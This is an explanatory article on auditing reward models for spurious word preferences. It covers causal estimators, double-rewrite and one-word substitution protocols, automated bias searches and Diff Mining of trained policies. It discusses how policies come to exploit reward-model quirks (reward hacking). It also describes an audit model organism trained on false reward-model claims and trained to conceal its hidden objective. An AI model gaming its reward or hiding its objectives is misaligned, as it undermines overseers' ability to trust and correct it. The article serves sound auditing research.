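$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[r(x,y(1)) \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,y(0)) \mid W=0]}_{\text{raw gap}} = \text{ATT} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[r(x,y(0)) \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,y(0)) \mid W=0]}_{\text{confounding}}.$$

If deleting "goblin" lowers the average in the example from 5.0 to 4.7, the ATT is 0.3. The other 0.9 points of the raw gap come from other differences between the responses with goblins and those without. OpenAI measured a raw gap of this kind with its natural pairs.

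For a rare word, the choice among the three effects matters a great deal. The ATE is a weighted average,

$$\text{ATE} = p\,\text{ATT} + (1-p)\,\text{ATU},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses with the word. Suppose one response in 1,000 mentions goblins, the ATT is +0.4 and the ATU is −0.6. The ATE is then about −0.60, and an auditor who reported only that number would conclude that the reward model penalizes goblins. Yet the word raises the average reward of the responses in which the policy actually uses it, and those are the responses that training would reinforce. The ATT is therefore the more useful number for an auditor who wants to know whether an existing habit will grow. The ATU is more relevant to whether the word might spread to responses where the policy doesn't yet use it.

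### Rewriting a response twice

Reber and colleagues estimated these effects for broad attributes such as sentiment and length, which no program can change by swapping a word. They prompted GPT-4o to rewrite each response and change only the attribute. But GPT-4o also corrected typos and tidied the formatting, so a rewritten response could score higher than the original for reasons unrelated to the attribute.

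Their solution was to rewrite the response a second time, back to its original state, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Let $\text{Re}(y,w)$ be the rewriter's version of $y$ with the attribute set to $w$. There are three ways to estimate the effect:

- The naive estimator uses no rewrites. It subtracts the average reward of the responses without the attribute from the average of those with it, which gives the raw gap.
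- The single-rewrite estimator compares each response with its rewrite. For a response that has the attribute, the difference is $r(x,y) - r(x,\text{Re}(y,0))$.
- The double-rewrite estimator, which is RATE, replaces the original with the rewrite of the rewrite. The difference becomes $r(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - r(x,\text{Re}(y,0))$.

For a response that lacks the attribute, RATE reverses the rewrite directions and uses $r(x,\text{Re}(y,1)) - r(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))$. The average over responses that started with the attribute estimates the ATT, and the average over the others estimates the ATU.

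To show when the errors cancel, Reber and colleagues divide a response into the attribute $W$, the features $Z$ that the rewriter never touches (such as the topic), and the features $\xi$ that it may change by accident (such as spelling). They assume that the accidental changes follow the same distribution whether the rewriter is adding the attribute or removing it. They also assume that the reward is a sum,

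$$r(x,y) = r_{W,Z}(x,W,Z) + r_{\xi}(x,\xi),$$

so that correct spelling is worth the same number of points with or without the attribute. Write $\tilde\xi$ for the features as the rewriter leaves them. For a response with the attribute, the single-rewrite difference is on average

$$r_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) - r_{W,Z}(x,0,Z) + \Big(r_\xi(x,\xi) - \mathbb{E}\big[r_\xi(x,\tilde\xi)\big]\Big).$$

The term in large brackets is the difference in reward between the original spelling and the rewriter's spelling, and it distorts the estimate. In the double-rewrite difference, both texts have been through the rewriter, so $\mathbb{E}[r_\xi(x,\tilde\xi)]$ cancels, leaving the effect of the attribute, $r_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) - r_{W,Z}(x,0,Z)$.

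Reber and colleagues say the method works under these conditions, but they don't claim that every rewriter meets them. The assumption about direction could easily fail for a word like "goblin". A language model might build a joke around a goblin when asked to add one, and might make the whole sentence blander when asked to remove one. The double rewrite would then count the joke's effect as the word's effect.

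### Typos and length

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a movie review starts with a vowel, an attribute that shouldn't matter. They added typos to a chosen share of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to change its first letter, and FsfairX, an open reward model, scored the results. One review, with typos in about 30 percent of its words, scored as follows.

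| Version | Opening | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of" | −7.6 |
| Rewritten to start with a consonant | "Great to see some of" | −5.6 |
| Rewritten to start with a vowel again | "It was great to see some of" | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimator compares the original with the first rewrite, and by this estimate starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. The double-rewrite estimator compares the two rewrites and shows no effect. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates likewise became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

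The experiment is a favourable case, since GPT-4o corrects nearly all typos whichever direction the rewrite goes. A second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should also be close to zero. The researchers selected reviews so that length and positive sentiment became increasingly correlated. The naive estimate rose with the correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

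For several reward models that developers use, ranked near the top of RewardBench, the naive estimator also gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons. Longer answers also tend to be more complete, and the naive estimator counts the value of the extra content as an effect of length. One of the models, OffsetBias, was built to remove several biases of FsfairX, including its preference for length. By the double-rewrite estimate, it reduced that preference less than it had seemed to, and it may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

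The finding depends on how the answers were lengthened. GPT-4o was told to make each answer longer and change nothing else, which encourages padding. A reward model could give no extra score for padding and still give higher scores to the kind of long answer that a policy learns to write.

Poorly defined attributes cause a more serious problem. One dataset response called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup but had a negative sentiment label. GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive ("a wonderful example") and then back to negative ("a disappointing example"). The original and the two rewrites scored 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051. Comparing the two rewrites shows a large effect of sentiment, but only because the second rewrite is negative and the original was not. Determining whether a response contains "goblin" is much easier than determining its sentiment.

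Rewriting is cheap enough to use on a large scale. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 on two rewrites of each of 25,000 movie reviews. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog (2025)* uses their procedure to make pairs of texts that are roughly equal in length but differ in the amount of a feature such as jargon. It then compares the reward models' choices with the majority choice of human judges.

Reber and colleagues acknowledge that RATE measures only the reward model, and that they don't know how its sensitivity to an attribute carries over to a policy trained on it. A reward model's sensitivity and its effect on outputs can diverge widely. In the keyword experiment, reward models that scored "AI" lower in matched pairs still made the word more common under best-of-N sampling.

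### Substituting one word

For a single word, an auditor can avoid most of the problems with rewriters by making the edit with a fixed rule. If a program replaces "goblin" with "culprit" and changes nothing else, reversing the replacement restores the original response exactly, so the single and double estimators give the same answer and there are no accidental corrections to cancel.

Fairness researchers used this design before anyone applied it to reward models. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that estimate the probability that an online comment is toxic. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" 98 percent and "Some people are straight" 2 percent. It gave "Some people are Muslim" 46 percent and "Some people are Christian" 4 percent. Earlier research had traced the problem to training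 data in which words like "gay" were relatively frequent in comments labelled toxic, and a reward model can acquire a word preference in the same way.

Garg and colleagues tested for what they call counterfactual token fairness, which requires the classifier's output to stay about the same when one identity word replaces another. Given a list of identity words, a program takes each pair of words $a$ and $a'$ and swaps every $a$ in a comment for $a'$ and every $a'$ for $a$. With $\Phi(x)$ as the set of altered versions of comment $x$ and $f$ as the classifier's output, the gap for that comment is

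$$\text{gap}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \Phi(x)}\,\big|f(x) - f(x')\big|.$$

The baseline's average gap was 0.140 on non-toxic comments of up to ten tokens. The researchers used short comments because a swap is more likely to make sense in them. An audit for a word preference should leave out the absolute value, because absolute differences average to a positive gap even if the reward model has no preference. Uplift keeps the sign of each difference, so random errors cancel over many pairs.

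Garg and colleagues also identified swaps that should change the score. "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so equal toxicity scores would be wrong. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. In a word audit, the equivalent is a response in which the word is needed for a correct answer, such as "frog" in an answer about tadpoles.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, scored sentences that differed in one pronoun, such as "she" and "he". They tested 16 dedicated reward models and 11 policies, using each policy's implicit reward as the score. Each prompt began a sentence about someone in a given occupation, and the response completed it, starting with the pronoun. Both versions had the same number of tokens. The female version won about 22 to 77 percent of the 240 pairs, depending on the model. Of the dedicated reward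 models, six favoured the male version, four favoured the female version, and six had no clear preference.

The same study shows how fragile one-word results can be. When the researchers scored the same texts again with a different batch size (the number of texts the computer processes at once), between 2 and 20 percent of the pronoun decisions flipped, depending on the model. Batch size affects only rounding in the arithmetic, but some of the reward differences were no larger than the rounding error. Adding the instruction "Complete the following sentence" to the prompt changed 9 to 32 percent of decisions. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, this instruction raised the female version's win rate from 27 to 39 percent.

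When the researchers compared "she" with the neutral "they", they also had to change "was" to "were" in 34 of the 240 pairs. Skywork's model preferred the neutral version in 76 percent of those pairs and 54 percent of the others. Two other models showed a similar difference, so the comparison partly measured the effect of changing the verb.

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added a short sentence to the start of otherwise identical responses. One of their reward models, built on Llama 2 7B and trained on upvotes from a Reddit legal advice forum, preferred "I am a woman." to "I am a man." in 90 percent of cases. But it also preferred "I am a man." to no added sentence in 93 percent of cases. An auditor who ran only the second comparison might have reported a strong preference for men, when the model apparently favored either introduction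 over none. Only the comparison between the two sentences isolates the word. Testing a neutral sentence such as "I am a driver." would help show whether the preference is related to gender.

Both studies edited the response. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) also changed the prompt in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, and found that a Skywork reward model scored the same response higher when the prompt described a white or male person. A shift that applies equally to every response to a prompt cancels in training, so an auditor has to edit the response to find out whether the reward encourages a word.

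### A protocol for one-word edits

The steps below combine these lessons and share one example, an invented response to the prompt "Why does my script throw five errors?" The response reads, "You have one bug wearing five hats. The missing bracket on line 12 is the goblin behind every error."

1. **Find the word in real rollouts.** Search the policy's own responses, and set aside those in which the word is part of the answer (say, because the user asked about folklore) or part of a fixed name such as "goblin shark". Demir and colleagues protected phrases like "Black Friday" from their race swaps for the same reason. The example passes, since nobody asked about goblins.

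2. **Choose a replacement that fits the sentence.** A thesaurus might offer "imp" for "goblin", but the plain word for a bracket that breaks a script is "culprit". As its title indicates, *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution (2025)* makes this distinction. In some of its tests, people saw the sentence with the original word hidden and picked the most suitable substitute, which is a good way to choose replacements for an audit too.

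3. **Swap the word in place.** The replacement should have the same number of tokens and stand in the same position. If the response mentions goblins three times, all three mentions have to change. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification (2022)* extends substitution to texts with several sensitive words. Demir and colleagues designed their rules so that applying the swap twice returns the original text, which is an easy test for mistakes in the program.

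4. **Make the opposite edit.** Find responses that lack the word but have a place for it, and put it in. Suppose another rollout for the same prompt reads: "The script reports five errors with a single cause. The missing bracket on line 12 is the culprit behind every error." The edit changes "culprit" to "goblin".

5. **Check grammar and meaning before looking at any scores.** Someone should read both versions without knowing which is the original, and discard the pair if either is broken or if they make different claims. Common faults are "a" before a vowel and a verb that no longer agrees. The example avoids the first because "the" precedes the word.

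6. **Add placebo swaps.** These replace one neutral word with another, to show how much the score moves when any word changes. *EQUITRIAGE (2026)*, an audit of language models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care, includes a swap of this type. Its main test changes a patient's gender and first name together, and a separate test changes only the name, from "Keisha" to "Aaliyah", within the same gender and race. In the example, the placebo replaces "culprit" with "problem".

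7. **Add controls of similar frequency.** These guard against the advantage that Christian and colleagues found for common words. They should include a rare word that isn't playful and a rare word that is. Assume that "saboteur" and "rascal" are about as rare as "goblin".

8. **Score every version under the same prompt and settings.** Score the original twice, in different batches, to measure the numerical noise.

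The invented scores might look like this. The last column subtracts the score of the version with "culprit" in the same response.

| Response | Word in the sentence | Reward | Difference from "culprit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playful | "goblin" (original) | 4.10 | +0.35 |
| Playful | "goblin", scored again | 4.09 | +0.34 |
| Playful | "culprit" | 3.75 | 0 |
| Playful | "problem" (placebo) | 3.80 | +0.05 |
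| Playful | "saboteur" (rare) | 3.65 | −0.10 |
| Playful | "rascal" (rare and playful) | 4.00 | +0.25 |
| Playful | no word ("is the behind every error") | 2.90 | −0.85 |
| Plain | "culprit" (original) | 4.40 | 0 |
| Plain | "goblin" | 4.15 | −0.25 |
| Plain | "rascal" | 4.10 | −0.30 |

In the playful response, "goblin" scores 0.35 points higher than "culprit", a much larger difference than the placebo swap or numerical noise produces. Rarity doesn't explain the gain, since "saboteur" scores lower than "culprit". Playfulness explains most of it, since "rascal" scores 0.25 points higher than "culprit". That leaves only 0.10 points attributable to "goblin" itself.

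The meaning of the uplift depends on the replacement word. Replacing the original with a literal word like "culprit" measures the effect of using a playful metaphor, while replacing it with another playful word like "rascal" comes closer to measuring a preference for the original word itself. An auditor should report both results, and preferably use several replacements of each type, since a reward model may have a preference about "rascal" too.

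An audit needs more than one pair, and how many depends on how much the score differences vary. To judge whether the average difference for "goblin" is unusual, an auditor could make 99 different placebo swaps between neutral words across the same kind of responses and calculate the average uplift of each. If the reward model treated "goblin" like the neutral words, its uplift would exceed all 99 in only about one in 100 audits.

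### Limits of one-word edits

The row with no word shows the effect of deleting "goblin" instead of replacing it. "The missing bracket on line 12 is the behind every error" scores 2.90, so the apparent uplift of "goblin" is 1.20, more than three times the difference from "culprit". The penalty for the broken sentence accounts for 0.85 points of that uplift. Deletion is safe only for words that the sentence doesn't need grammatically, such as "truly" in "a truly useful tool", and even then it makes the response shorter.

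Insertion can have the opposite effect, making a reward model appear to penalise a word it actually rewards, because a clumsily inserted word lowers the score whatever the word is. Juzek and Ward had a similar problem when ChatGPT inserted words into abstracts where they didn't fit. In the example, adding "goblin" to the plain response lowers its score by 0.25, but adding "rascal" lowers it by 0.30. The reward model therefore seems to penalise a joke in a sober explanation rather than the word "goblin".

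Random word deletions give another point of comparison. *reWordBench (2025)* measures how reward models' scores and rankings change after alterations that should not affect the ranking. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics (2025)* describes one of these alterations as deleting a randomly chosen word from the prompt and the response if the text stays similar enough. An auditor could make such deletions in the response alone to estimate how much a small flaw lowers a reward model's score.

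Averages over edited pairs can also hide a preference that depends on style. Swapping "culprit" for "goblin" adds 0.35 points in the playful response and subtracts 0.25 in the plain one, for an average of +0.05, the same as the placebo. Yet training on this reward would clearly encourage a policy to use "goblin" in playful responses. RATE's assumption of a simple sum also rules out this dependence on context for any feature that the rewriter might change. To detect it, an auditor has to report the uplift separately for each style of response, or edit both the word and the surrounding style and score all four combinations.

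Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a case in which one-word swaps misleadingly showed almost no bias. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, chose the female pronoun in 51 percent of pairs. But when the choice was between a sentence that fitted a gender stereotype and one that contradicted it, ArmoRM preferred the stereotype in about 67 percent of 242 pairs, the strongest such preference among the five models they examined closely. These sentences differed in more than one word, so other differences may explain part of the result. Still, a test that changes only a pronoun can't detect a preference for what a sentence says about women or men.

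Finally, substitution works only on responses that have a suitable place for the word. Most answers contain no "culprit" to replace, so the opposite edit estimates the ATU for an unusual subset of responses. For other responses, an auditor has to let a language model add a phrase or sentence, then use the double rewrite to account for the model's other changes.

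## Searching for preferences nobody suspected

An auditor must choose a word to test before edited pairs can measure its effect, as OpenAI did with "goblin". Scoring every token in the vocabulary avoids that choice but can't test longer phrases. Researchers have since automated the search for candidates, either by using a language model to suggest what might raise a reward model's scores or by looking for words that became more probable in the trained policy.

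### Candidates proposed by a language model

Wang and colleagues searched for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each candidate bias was a short description of a response feature, such as ending with "Hope this helps!" The researchers wrote 20 topics by hand, including Python debugging, political opinions and workplace emails, and had language models generate user prompts for each. They searched each topic separately because a reward model may favour a feature only for certain requests.

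The search works as follows:

1. **Sample and score.** Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. **Propose.** A language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and lists features that distinguish them. The instructions don't mention reward models, because the language model might then repeat biases it had read about. The scores are also reversed, so the answers with the highest rewards look like the worst ones. This steers the proposals towards features that seem like faults. After merging similar proposals, the researchers start with 64 candidates.
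3. **Test.** Another language model rewrites sampled responses to add the feature. The reward model scores both versions, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one.
4. **Select.** The program discards some of the candidates with the lowest uplift and some of those the judge picked most often. From the rest it keeps the candidates closest to the Pareto frontier. A candidate is on the frontier if no other candidate does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.
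5. **Vary.** A language model writes four variations of each of the 16 survivors, which then compete with the originals. After five rounds of testing, at most ten candidates remain.

To be selected, a feature must meet the earlier definition of a bias. It must have a positive uplift, and the judge must pick the response with it in less than half of the pairs. To save money, the researchers used the original response instead of a rewrite with the feature removed, since most features were rare in the samples. Any accidental improvement by the rewriter therefore counts towards the uplift, which is the problem double rewriting was meant to solve. Using the originals also weakens the comparison for common features. One final candidate was already present in 33.1 percent of the original responses, so both versions had the feature in about a third of its pairs.

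### Guarding against lucky candidates

A search on one topic tests 320 candidates. Even if none of them affected the reward, about 16 would show a positive uplift with p < 0.05 by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore retested the finalists on new prompts and applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates tested. Because the search had not used these prompts, the correction had to count only the ten or so finalists. A finalist needed an uncorrected p-value below about 0.005 for both the reward model and the judge. Correcting for all 320 candidates would have required a p-value below 0.00016.

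The search had used only GPT-5 mini as a rewriter. For the later tests, the researchers added Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning that models from different companies are less likely to make the same accidental changes. After removing duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind, they had 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

They tested these 17 on a third set of prompts and required the effect to appear with at least two of the three rewriters. If the p-values for the three rewriters are $p_1 < p_2 < p_3$, the combined value is

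$$p = 2p_2.$$

They multiplied this by 17 and required the result to be below 0.01. For example, p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.4 give 2 × 0.0002 × 17 = 0.0068. This passes even though one rewriter shows no effect, but a strong effect from only one rewriter would not be enough.

This precaution mattered. For one candidate, long bullet points in answers about TikTok videos, the uplift was 6.37 with GPT-5 mini but only 0.27 with Claude Haiku and 0.99 with Grok. GPT-5 mini had probably changed something besides the bullet points. Its pairs gave the largest uplift for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected by chance. The search seems to have partly selected candidates that suited GPT-5 mini's rewriting.

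### Ten biases and a polite phrase

Ten of the 17 candidates were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows three of them and two that failed. Each cell gives the results for GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku and Grok, in that order.

| Feature | Uplift | Share picked by the judge | Significant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Both |
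| Suggests a mental health professional to someone who believes a conspiracy theory | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | Both |
| Encourages such a person to gather evidence | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 0.32, 0.55, 0.11 | Both |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Reward model only |
| Long bullet points in TikTok ideas | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | Judge only |

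The count of ten is slightly generous. Eight of the features met both conditions, a positive uplift and a low share of judge picks, with at least two rewriters. The other two features met each condition with two rewriters, but not the same two, and only GPT-5 mini's pairs met both. One of these features is encouraging someone to gather evidence. The other is describing common mistakes that get people caught, in response to requests for help with unethical behaviour.

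Some descriptions captured only a special case of a broader preference. For questions about made-up events, the reward model favoured responses that included an unsourced quotation from a named official, with an uplift of 1.1 to 1.3. Wang and colleagues then wrote a more general description themselves, covering responses that gave specific but false details about the event, and its uplift was 2.52. A preference for a word found by such a search could likewise be part of a wider one, as a preference for "goblin" might be part of a preference for playful prose.

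The result most relevant to word preferences is that adding "Hope this helps!" to answers about Python raised the reward by nearly a point with every rewriter. This effect was among the most statistically certain in the study. But the judge picked the version with the phrase exactly half the time, so the effect fails the second condition. It had passed that condition on the validation prompts, so the further test on new prompts was worthwhile.

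"Hope this helps!" is therefore not a bias under the definition. That seems reasonable for a single answer, since a polite closing does no harm. But a policy trained on this reward might end every answer with it, and users would probably find that irritating. OpenAI's objection to goblins was also about frequency. A judge that sees one pair at a time can't detect this kind of overuse.

The second condition is also hard to meet. Every candidate that passed had a judge share of 0.40 or lower with at least two rewriters, and swapping one word in a long answer will rarely lower the share that far. An auditor looking for verbal tics should therefore also keep candidates that raise the reward without affecting the judge's preference, and decide separately whether they would be a problem if they became common.

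### From a typing error to triple spaces

Varying the candidates can reveal unexpected preferences. The search that uncovered the triple-space bias, for example, began when one of the sampled responses happened to contain a typo.

| Round | Candidate | Uplift | Share picked by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
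| 2 | Wider gaps between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces in place of one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two candidates lowered the reward, so neither was a bias. They probably survived because the judge disliked few other candidates more. The third candidate reversed the sign of the uplift. A search that kept only candidates with a positive uplift would have stopped at the typing errors.

Wang and colleagues found the effect of triple spaces while studying questions about politics, then measured the uplift on all 20 topics, using 240 pairs per topic. It was positive for 13 topics and negative for seven, ranging from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. The average across topics was only +0.07, so an auditor who pooled all the prompts would have found almost no effect.

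### What the search can miss

To check whether the first step overlooks real preferences, the researchers planted some. They used one reward model as both the reward model and the judge. For any response with a chosen feature, they added a fixed bonus to the reward model's score and subtracted the same amount from the judge's score. They also added random noise to represent the other reasons that scores differ. The planted preferences were for section headings, lists and openings such as "Sure" or "Certainly", the last of which is close to a word preference.

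The language model often proposed the affirmative opening even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the proposals don't depend strictly on differences in score, which makes the result less reassuring. A language model may guess "Sure" because it is an obvious habit of chatbots. The frequency of a feature mattered more. Success was highest when a substantial share of the responses had the feature and a substantial share lacked it. Each setting had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.

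This is a serious limitation for rare words. If one response in 1,000 mentions goblins, a sample of 500 responses will contain none about 61 percent of the time, and nothing in the sample would then prompt the language model to propose them. Variation can partly make up for this. Five of the 17 final candidates, including triple spaces and "Hope this helps!", appeared in none of the original responses. But variation has to start from something related, and it's hard to say what would have led to "goblin".

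Wang and colleagues also compared their search with a flat one, which wrote all 320 candidates at the start and tested them once. A third version used fewer rounds with more variations in each. To score the results, they sorted the biases found by uplift and gave less credit to any that resembled an earlier one:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i R(A_i)\Big(1 - \max_{j<i}\,\langle e_i, e_j\rangle\Big).$$

Here $R(A_i)$ is the uplift of feature $A_i$, $e_i$ is a numerical representation of its description, and $\langle e_i, e_j\rangle$ is close to 1 when two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. The five-round search did best and the flat search worst. The researchers ran each version only once, and only six topics produced biases to compare, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

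They acknowledge that they probably did not find all of the reward model's biases. They tested only one family of reward models, mainly because of the cost of the judge.

### When the judge has the same preference

If the judge has the same preference as the reward model, the judge's share rises above 0.5 and the search discards the candidate, however large the uplift. Shared preferences are to be expected with words, because reward models and judges both start as language models, and Christian and colleagues showed that reward models inherit word preferences from the language models they start as. Models from different developers can also favour the same words, as Parikh's result for "serendipity" suggests. A reward model may also have learned a preference from an AI judge's choices, in which case a similar judge would not treat it as a fault.

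Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, provided it is capable and aligned with human values. To support this, they print sample pairs so readers can see that the rewritten responses are worse. But these samples only confirm that the reported biases are real, and give no information about candidates that the judge wrongly approved.

How much a shared history matters depends on where the preference came from. GPT-4.1, the judge in the keyword experiment, would have exposed the reward model's preference for "AI" because it had no such preference itself. If GPT-4.1 had favoured the word, it would have passed that preference on to the reward model and then judged it acceptable in the audit.

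Another reward model can replace the judge. Wang and colleagues note that their method can search for features that one model rewards and another penalises. The four outside reward models that Hahm and colleagues tested would have worked well for this, since all four gave lower average scores to matched responses with "AI". A reward model with a different base model and different preference data would be the best choice. The auditor has to ask people about candidates that every available model rewards.

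### Explanations tested in both directions

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead used recorded human preferences as the standard. It trained a small language model, the explainer, to read two responses to the same prompt and describe what might have earned one a higher reward.

The explainer first learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. The researchers then tested its own explanations with two edits to the responses. They added the described feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward, and removed the feature from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its reward. Explanations that passed both tests became preferred examples in a round of DPO training, and others became rejected examples.

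Requiring both edits to succeed protects against some errors by the rewriter. If the rewriter also tidies up the responses it edits, the reward will tend to rise after both edits, so an irrelevant feature will pass the first test but fail the second. This doesn't protect against every error, though. In one example, the rewriter was supposed to add a question asking which type of wave the user meant, but it also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. The reward rose from −4.156 to −1.688, and some of that gain may have come from the deletion.

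For the reward model FsfairX, 48.4 percent of the best explainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 35.6 percent for GPT-4o and 21.1 percent for an older method that chose from a fixed list of features. If each edit moved the reward up or down at random, a quarter of explanations would pass, so GPT-4o did only moderately better than chance and the older method did no better than chance. The tests also counted a change of any size as a success. An explanation that passes is a reasonable candidate for an audit, but one response pair can't establish a general preference.

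To find biases, He and colleagues took 50 response pairs for each reward model and kept an explanation only if it met two requirements. The reward model had to disagree with the human preference about which response was better, and the explanation had to pass both edits. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered what remained. For a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, this left six biases:

- padding that repeats the same content
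- polished or prestigious wording
- restating the user's own details
- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
- more decisive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

Some of these preferences suggest words to test, though none is a preference for a particular word. To illustrate decisive wording, the researchers changed "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy". An auditor could make the same swap in many responses and measure the uplift of "should" over "can".

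The human filter doesn't rely on a judge model's preferences, but it has other weaknesses. Fifty pairs is a small sample. If the reward model's ranking matched the human choice on three quarters of them, only 12 or 13 would be left to explain. Human choices are also noisy, and a person may have chosen the other response for a reason unrelated to the feature, such as a factual error in the response the reward model scored higher. The disagreement then shows that the reward model made a mistake on that pair, but not that the feature caused it or that people dislike the feature. Finally, the 50 pairs may have come from UltraFeedback, the study's main source of response pairs. Its preference labels are AI feedback, so the filter would then be using another model's preferences instead of people's.

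### Training the biases out

He and colleagues then used the biases they had found to retrain the reward models. For each bias, they took 500 pairs from a public preference dataset and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response. A separate GPT-4o call checked that the chosen response was still better and that only the rejected one had the feature. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 of 3,000 pairs passed the checks. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and fine-tuned the reward model on the mix. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

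The table gives each model's score before retraining, after the control training and after the targeted training. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general ability.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2, 74.8, 77.8 | 62.6, 65.1, 70.4 | 58.6, 59.4, 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2, 76.2, 78.7 | 69.0, 70.1, 74.5 | 63.5, 61.6, 62.2 |
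| Skywork 1.7B | 76.9, 77.6, 78.0 | 75.8, 76.4, 76.6 | 70.7, 71.5, 70.3 |

The targeted data helped, but less than a before-and-after comparison suggests. On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60 to 71 percent of the improvement. The targeted pairs made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, where they added 5.3 points beyond the control for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral-7B. The Skywork model barely changed on any benchmark. These benchmarks cover many kinds of fault, so an auditor would still have to measure a particular preference's uplift again to check whether it had disappeared.

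Auditors can also look for candidates inside the reward model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks another model's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to interpret. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a reward model but doubted that their version could find spurious features across a large dataset without guidance. Wang and colleagues tried something similar at first with little success, but they still consider the approach worth studying.

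### Favoured tokens in the trained policy

An outside auditor often has no access to the reward model. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) starts from the policy instead and looks for tokens that training made more likely. The method needs versions of the policy from before and after the training, with the same tokenizer.

Both versions read the same ordinary text, such as web pages. At every position, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. For token $v$ after text $x$, the method calculates

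$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x),$$

where $\ell$ is the logit. At any one position, this equals the change in the token's log-probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens. It therefore ranks the tokens in the same order as the log ratio in DPO's implicit reward.

The program lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then counts how many lists each token appears on. Kocher and colleagues recommend using 1,000 texts and the first 30 positions of each, which gives 30,000 lists. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a token would appear on about 23 of them by chance, so one that appears on thousands stands out.

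Counting across many positions also addresses the flaw that led Christian and colleagues to weight the log ratio by probability, because a code fragment with a large but meaningless change at one position gets only one count. Unlike the weighted score, counting can detect a token that remains improbable everywhere. For example, "goblin" could make the list after a sentence about tax law even if neither version would write it there.

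The researchers tested Diff Mining on a model released for practising audits in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). The model copies one from an earlier exercise in which four teams of people looked for a hidden objective. Its developers trained it on 52 false claims about what reward models favour and trained it to conceal its objective. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of these claims without any questions specific to them. The top four tokens were variants of "AI", since all the claims were about AI. The eighth was "chocolate", which matches the claim that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate even when it doesn't belong.

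This is impressive for a method that only counts tokens, but the researchers had the list of claims when they matched tokens to it. Some matches are loose, such as the one between "Tech" and a claim that reward models like responses that tell users to keep up with technology. An auditor who saw "Tech" without the list might not have known how to interpret it.

A favoured token also doesn't prove that a reward model prefers the word. In this test, the model had learned false claims about 52 reward model preferences from its training material, so no reward model needed to have any of those preferences. The favoured tokens reflected the topics of that material and often didn't match the claimed preferences. "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, ranked fifth, but the claim was that reward models penalize a certain feature of Kotlin code. "Hindi" was on the list because of a claim that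 they penalize English loanwords in Hindi.

Training material can leave other traces. Kocher and colleagues used a statistical technique to group the tokens favoured by a model trained on false documents about cake baking and Python comments. One group was mostly about cakes and another about code, but a third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the documents' headings.

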